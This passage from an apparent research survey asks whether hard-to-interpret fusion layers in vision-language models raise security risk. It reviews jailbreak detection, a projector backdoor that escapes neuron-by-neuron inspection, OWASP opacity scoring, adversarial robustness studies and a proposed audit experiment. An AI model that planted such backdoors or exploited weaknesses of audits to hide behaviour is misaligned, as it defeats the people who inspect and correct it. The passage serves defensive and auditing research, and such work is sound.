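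Some of the high scores may come from differences between datasets. In the image tests, the unsafe examples came from attack benchmarks and the safe ones from a general test of visual abilities, so the two groups differed in more than safety. On XSTest, a text benchmark with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the AUROC for LLaVA was 0.87, compared with 0.997 on the easiest image set.

HiddenDetect also depends on the model's tendency to refuse. In SSU-Bench, when a model identified a hazard but not its significance, the representation at the last position moved only 13% to 24% as far towards "unsafe" as in correct cases. A detector that reads this position would probably get only a weak signal in those cases.

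### Backdoors in the projector

Some safety problems start before the model combines the image and text. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model during training and that appears only when the input has a particular feature. *ProjLens* (2026) studied backdoored versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which only the projector had changed. These small changes were enough to create a backdoor, and the models still learned their ordinary task.

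For the four working backdoors, a small classifier could distinguish affected images from ordinary ones in the projector's output, with F1 scores of 71% to 98%. But no individual neurons responded specifically to affected images, so checking neurons one at a time would not have revealed the backdoors.

In the projector's weights, too, the overall change from the clean version was spread over many directions, but the part that mattered for the backdoor lay in only a few. Removing the two strongest components of the change raised accuracy on affected images from 6.0% to 70.5% for one backdoor, but for another, the same kind of removal improved a caption score only from 0.37 to 0.42 at best. This repair also requires a clean copy of the projector, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

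The backdoor shifted all visual tokens in the projector's output in nearly the same direction, for both ordinary and affected images, but by different amounts. For one backdoor, the model's probability of giving the hidden response to ordinary images rose from 13% to 51%, although its answers looked normal. Because the shift is already present before the first fusion layer, a researcher who examined only the fusion layers might find the effect there and look for its cause in the wrong part of the model.

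## Whether a low score indicates a security risk

Suppose a VLM advises drivers at junctions, and an auditor finds that one of its fusion layers has a low interpretability score. The case for treating that layer as a security risk has two premises:

1. A low score means that defenders cannot inspect the layer.
2. A layer that defenders cannot inspect can hide behaviour that attackers could exploit.

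From these it is supposed to follow that low-scoring layers are riskier than high-scoring ones.

### What the argument assumes

A low score means that a particular tool can't interpret much of a layer, but a defender can inspect more of the same layer by switching from LogitLens to LatentLens. Defenders also have methods that don't require a description of the hidden states. Activation patching can locate the positions that carry a safety verdict, and FlowGuard needs only the model's output probabilities. A high score doesn't guarantee a useful inspection, because sparse autoencoder features from text models with random weights can score about as well as features from trained models.

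The second premise, that unreadable layers can hide exploitable behaviour, is true but weak, because readable layers can hide it too. In SSU-Bench, models often identified a hazard correctly when asked about it but still judged the combination of image and request safe. A defender who read "red light" from the visual tokens would have found nothing wrong with them.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if exploitable flaws are about as common in low-scoring layers as in high-scoring ones, and neither premise supports that.

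### The chance of missing a flaw

A better version of the argument is about the audit as well as the layer. Let p be the probability that a layer has an exploitable flaw, and d the probability that an audit with the available tools finds a flaw that exists. If defenders repair every flaw they find, the probability that one remains is

p(1 − d)

If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the layer is flawed anyway is

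p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Here are three layers with invented values:

| Layer | Probability of a flaw | Chance that the audit finds it | Flaw exists and goes unnoticed | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 10% | 80% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Opaque, equally likely to be flawed | 10% | 30% | 7% | 7.2% |
| Opaque, rarely flawed | 2% | 30% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

When the two kinds of layer are equally likely to be flawed, opacity more than triples the chance that a flaw survives the audit. This version also holds up against the objection about lenses, because a defender who has only LogitLens is less able to find flaws, whatever LatentLens might have shown. But the risk then depends on both the layer and the tools, and a better tool reduces it without any change to the model. The last row shows that an opaque layer can still be the safer of the two.

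Hard-to-interpret fusion layers may also hurt defenders more than attackers. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, 36 of which assume black-box access, where the attacker can't see the model's internals. Such attackers don't need to interpret the layers, so a low score doesn't hinder them. These are published studies, so the proportion may be different for attacks on deployed systems. But readable safety signals can also help attackers, because knowing how a model organises its combined representations makes those representations easier to manipulate.

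An interpretability score matters to security only if it predicts how often audits find real flaws. A lens that names objects in image patches, for example, may not help much in finding a backdoor.

### Exploitability, auditability and harm

"Risk" covers three quantities here, and they can vary independently:

- Exploitability is how easily an attacker can cause a wrong or harmful output through the layer.
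- Auditability is how likely defenders are to find a flaw in the layer with the tools they have.
- Harm is how much damage follows if an attack succeeds.

If e is the probability that an attacker finds and uses an unnoticed flaw, and H is the resulting damage, the expected damage is

p(1 − d) × e × H

An interpretability score is at best an indirect measure of d, and it does not measure H, which depends mainly on how people use the model. The same VLM could mislabel a traffic light in a photo album or lead a driver to run a red light. This difference in damage could easily outweigh any difference in how interpretable the layers are.

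### How OWASP scores opacity

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, includes a numerical score for opacity in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. AIVSS scores vulnerabilities in AI agents, which pursue goals and act through external tools, but doesn't score models or layers.

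An assessor starts with the vulnerability's severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10. The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors, including its autonomy, its access to tools, its memory and its opacity. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The ratings for opacity are:

| Rating | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | People can trace the agent's decisions fully, and its logs are deterministic |
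| 0.5 | Logs are partial or fragmented, and the reasoning is a "black box" |
| 1 | Visibility is low, and nobody can trace why the agent took an action |

If B is the CVSS score and F the sum of the ten ratings, the final score is

uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

final score = (B + uplift) × M

T is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists (the default), and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. M ranges from 0.67 for strong, tested mitigations to 1 for weak or absent ones.

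Suppose a vulnerability has a CVSS score of 6, the other nine factors add up to 5, and T and M have their default values of 0.97 and 1. An opacity rating of 0 gives a final score of 6 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.9, and a rating of 1 gives 6 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 8.3. Both are in the "High" band (7.0 to 8.9). Opacity alone can add at most a tenth of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. It has the same weight as every other factor, although OWASP names it among the most influential ones for several of its core risks, such as agents whose actions nobody can trace.

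AIVSS therefore treats opacity as something that makes a known vulnerability worse. It scores only vulnerabilities the assessor has found, so it leaves out the chance of missing one, which is the main reason to worry about an opaque layer. The opacity rating also depends on logs and on whether people can trace an agent's actions. A VLM with poorly understood fusion layers might get 0.5 for "black box" reasoning, but the assessor could decide that without a lens or an SAE. AIVSS supports the general idea that opacity aggravates risk, but it provides no evidence that a layer's interpretability score measures that risk.

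### Readable and robust image classifiers

There is more evidence on whether readable models are harder to exploit, most of it from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. A model is robust if only large alterations have this effect. Around 2018, researchers noticed that robust classifiers tend to have clearer saliency maps, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

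Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, gave this observation a mathematical form. If x is the image and g the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the pixels, they define the alignment of the image and the map as

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

For a two-class linear classifier with score z · x, the gradient is z. The shortest distance from x to the boundary between the classes is |x · z| / ‖z‖, which equals the alignment. An image that resembles its saliency map is therefore harder to push across the boundary.

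Real networks are not linear, so Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship on 16 small networks for handwritten digits and on ResNet50, a large network that they fine-tuned for photographs at seven settings. They varied robustness by penalising large gradients during training. Median alignment rose with median robustness in both groups, although it levelled off for the digits. Within a single model, digit images with higher alignment were harder to attack, but there was no visible correlation for photographs. The researchers attribute the lack of correlation to how far the photograph models are from linear.

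An auditor who ranks the layers of a single VLM needs a pattern that holds within that model. A pattern found by comparing models, rather than images, may not hold within any one of them.

These results also leave open which property causes the other. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the direction that matters here by training classifiers to have readable gradients. They took saliency maps from a robust model as targets, and trained new models to match the direction of the targets while keeping their own gradients small. As controls, they used maps from an ordinary model and maps with randomly shuffled pixels. The attack could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255:

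| Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Small gradients, no target maps | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Maps from an ordinary model | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Shuffled maps from a robust model | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Maps from a robust model | 85.7% | 46.6% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Training with meaningless shuffled targets raised accuracy under attack to 29.2%, so most of the improvement over standard training doesn't require a readable map. Intact maps from a robust model added another 17 points. In a separate experiment with digits, accuracy under attack fell as Noack and colleagues shuffled more of each map, even though the gradients also became smaller, so gradient size can't explain the whole effect.

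The content of the maps seems to matter, but the maps came from a model that was already robust, so they may have passed on some of its robustness along with their readability. Noack and colleagues argue against this explanation because accuracy rose from 39.9% to 46.6% when they smoothed the robust model's maps to make them easier to read. However, smoothed maps from an ordinary model did no better than shuffled ones. The researchers don't propose the method as a practical defence because it requires a model that is already robust.

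Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, used a different property, the stability of a map when someone alters the image. They studied maps whose values add up to the score for a class. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a traffic light a score of 3 for "red" and 1 for "green". To change the answer, an attack must bring "green" at least level with "red", for example by moving both scores to 2. The total of the "red" map must then fall by 1 and that of the "green" map must rise by 1. In general, if y is the original class and y′ the new one, the average change in the two maps is at least

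½ [f_y(x) − f_y′(x)]

where f is the score on the unaltered image. An attack on a confident classifier therefore can't succeed without changing the maps, so training that keeps the maps stable should also protect the answer.

On small photographs attacked with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, two versions of this training gave accuracies of 27% and 29%, compared with 17% for training on adversarial examples and 6% for standard training. With changes of up to 4 steps, this training had no advantage over training on adversarial examples. When Boopathy and colleagues kept only the map for the correct class stable, accuracy at 8 steps was 6.5%, hardly better than with standard training, so the benefit depended on how they measured interpretation.

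These studies define "interpretability" differently. Etmann and colleagues measured how closely a saliency map resembles the image, Noack and colleagues measured how closely it matches a target map, and Boopathy and colleagues measured how little it changes under attack. All three measures apply to explanations of a whole classifier, not to the hidden states of one layer.

### Superposition as a common cause

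Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a reason why layers that are hard to interpret might also be easier to attack. Superposition lets features interfere with each other. If feature i has activation a_i and direction v_i, the reading for feature j is

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over i ≠ j

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It is usually small. But if fifty unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with "green light", and an altered photograph activates each of them by 0.1, they add 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "green light", even though the lamp is red and no single feature has changed much. The same overlap makes individual neurons hard to interpret.

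Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They controlled how many features a network stored by changing how often the features were active. Vulnerability to attacks built from the known feature directions correlated at about 0.99 with the number of features per dimension. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

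Vulnerability also depended on how the network arranged its features. With a more standard attack, it dropped sharply when the features were in opposite pairs, and networks with the same amount of superposition could differ in robustness. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied attacks on networks in a synthetic classification task. Successful attacks on a network with fewer dimensions than classes closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had one dimension for every class, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

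Stevinson and colleagues then trained Vision Transformers on small photographs from ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. With two dimensions in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Both figures cover only successful attacks, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed. Attacks evidently still succeeded with ten dimensions, for reasons that had little to do with overlap at the output. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

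The effect can occur without an explicit narrow layer. With stronger weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, the network effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices may therefore increase interference without anyone intending it.

The closest link to an interpretability score comes from Gorton and Lewis's experiment with ResNet18, an image classifier. They trained SAEs on four versions of the model, one ordinary and three trained against attacks of increasing strength. At the same number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. Poorer reconstruction therefore went with greater vulnerability, as the argument predicts.

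But this experiment compares versions of a model, not layers. The researchers changed robustness and observed the effect on reconstruction, so the experiment doesn't show that improving a layer's score would make it more robust. They used reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition, which they could not measure directly in a real network. They give no other explanation for the better reconstruction, but robust models may use fewer directions, which would make their hidden states easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

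Another of their measurements suggests that scores from ordinary inputs may be misleading, because a layer that looks simple on those inputs can behave quite differently under a strong attack. In the last stage of an ordinary ResNet18, clean photographs activated 126 SAE features on average. Photographs altered by a one-step attack activated 128, and those altered by a stronger multi-step attack activated 351.

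### Whether the results transfer to fusion layers

Superposition could well have the same effect in fusion layers. Their hidden states must represent features of both the image and the question, and a concept can have one direction for images and another for text, which would increase the number of directions the layer needs. But image and text vectors also lie in mostly separate regions, which might limit interference between them. Stevinson and colleagues studied only the layer that produces the class scores, where every direction has a known label. They leave intermediate layers to future work because researchers would first have to find the features there with probes or SAEs, which make errors of their own.

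The earlier results on saliency maps are less likely to transfer. The relationship between alignment and robustness is exact for linear models and weakens as models become less linear. A model that correctly answers both "Must I stop?" and "May I go?" at a traffic light can't just add up evidence from the light and the question, so the relationship may be weak in the fusion layers, where the model combines the two.

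The threats also differ. The classifier studies all use tiny changes to pixels, but a VLM can fail without them, for instance when a harmless photograph and a harmless question are dangerous together. A backdoor in the projector doesn't require a flaw in the fusion layers either. Even when an attack does alter pixels, the weak point can be earlier in the model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes effective attacks on several VLMs that target only the vision encoder, and a perfect score for every fusion layer would not protect a model from them.

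Jain and colleagues describe combining inputs as a significant point of potential failure, but they base this on how the models are built and do not measure how vulnerable each layer is.

### Measuring vulnerability at each layer

Researchers can measure a layer's vulnerability without an interpretability score. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) compares how well attacks work when aimed at different layers of Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, from the vision encoder to the language model, but it doesn't compare the results with an interpretability score. The paper's "fusion module" is the projector, which isn't a fusion layer in the sense used here. Every photograph came with the same request to say what it showed, so the results reveal little about attacks on the combination of an image and a particular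 question.

*VIP* (2025), which studies two older VLMs, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, offers weak evidence against the claim. An attack worked when it covered layers up to the 24th and became much weaker when it extended further. In the earlier layers, each token still attended mainly to itself and its neighbours, so it corresponded to a particular image patch. The layers that were easier to relate to the image were therefore easier to attack. This is a single attack, and correspondence with image patches is not an interpretability score, so the result shows only that a layer could be both readable and vulnerable.

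No published study appears to have correlated interpretability scores for a VLM's layers with the success of attacks on those layers. The claim that low-scoring fusion layers are easier to exploit rests on an analogy with image classifiers.

### A test of the claim

A direct test would measure scores and vulnerability at every layer of many VLMs. The number of models matters more than the number of layers, because layers in the same model aren't independent cases. The 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, for example, share one training run, and each passes its output to the next. A few dozen models from different families would be a reasonable start, including some with bidirectional attention between image and text and some without a separate vision encoder.

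Researchers would calculate several scores from the same hidden states, such as the share of tokens that each lens makes readable and the reconstruction error of an SAE. They should score visual and text positions separately, since in many models only the text positions combine the image with the question. They should also include attacked inputs, because attacks can change hidden states a lot. A result that held for only one score would be evidence about that method rather than about interpretability.

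Vulnerability needs its own measure. One option is the smallest change δ to a layer's hidden states h that makes a correct answer wrong, relative to their size:

r = ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖

A small r means the layer is sensitive, but a change made directly to hidden states may be one that no photograph could produce. The researchers should therefore also start from altered photographs that already fool the model, and replace one layer's update with the same layer's update from the clean photograph. If the correct answer returns, that layer was important to the attack. They should not replace the complete hidden states at every position, because that would restore the correct answer at any layer.

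Asking the model both what colour a traffic light is and "Must I stop?" can help separate failures to perceive the image from failures to combine it with the question. If an altered photograph makes the model get both answers wrong, the attack probably damaged the visual information. If the model gets the colour right but the second answer wrong, the problem is more likely to lie in the fusion layers or in how later layers use their output.

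Depth is the most obvious source of a false result. LogitLens scores usually rise in later layers, and vulnerability may also change with depth for unrelated reasons. Consider four layers with invented values:

| Layer | Interpretability score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early, A | 10% | 60% |
| Early, B | 20% | 70% |
| Late, C | 60% | 20% |
| Late, D | 70% | 30% |

Across all four layers, the correlation between score and attack success is −0.90, which looks like strong support for the claim. Yet among layers of similar depth, the one with the higher score is easier to attack. The analysis should therefore compare layers at the same relative depth, for example with the model

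V_ml = a_m + g(l / L_m) + β s_ml + error

where V_ml is the vulnerability of layer l in model m (higher means easier to attack), s_ml is its score, and L_m is the number of layers. The term a_m allows some models to be more vulnerable overall, and the curve g accounts for depth. The claim predicts a negative β, and the estimate should also predict vulnerability in models that the researchers did not use to fit it.

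A correlation would still not show that low readability causes vulnerability. To test that, researchers could train copies of a VLM to have higher scores at chosen layers and train control copies towards shuffled targets, as Noack and colleagues did. If both groups became equally robust, the improvement would come from the extra training constraint rather than from readability.

Measuring auditability requires a separate experiment. Researchers could plant known flaws at different layers in copies of a model, mix these with unmodified copies, and ask auditors to find the flaws with one tool at a time, without telling them which copies were modified. The share of flaws they find, at a fixed rate of false alarms, is a direct estimate of d. If interpretability scores predicted that share but not attack success, auditors could use the scores to decide where they need better tools, but not to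 identify which layers are easiest to attack.
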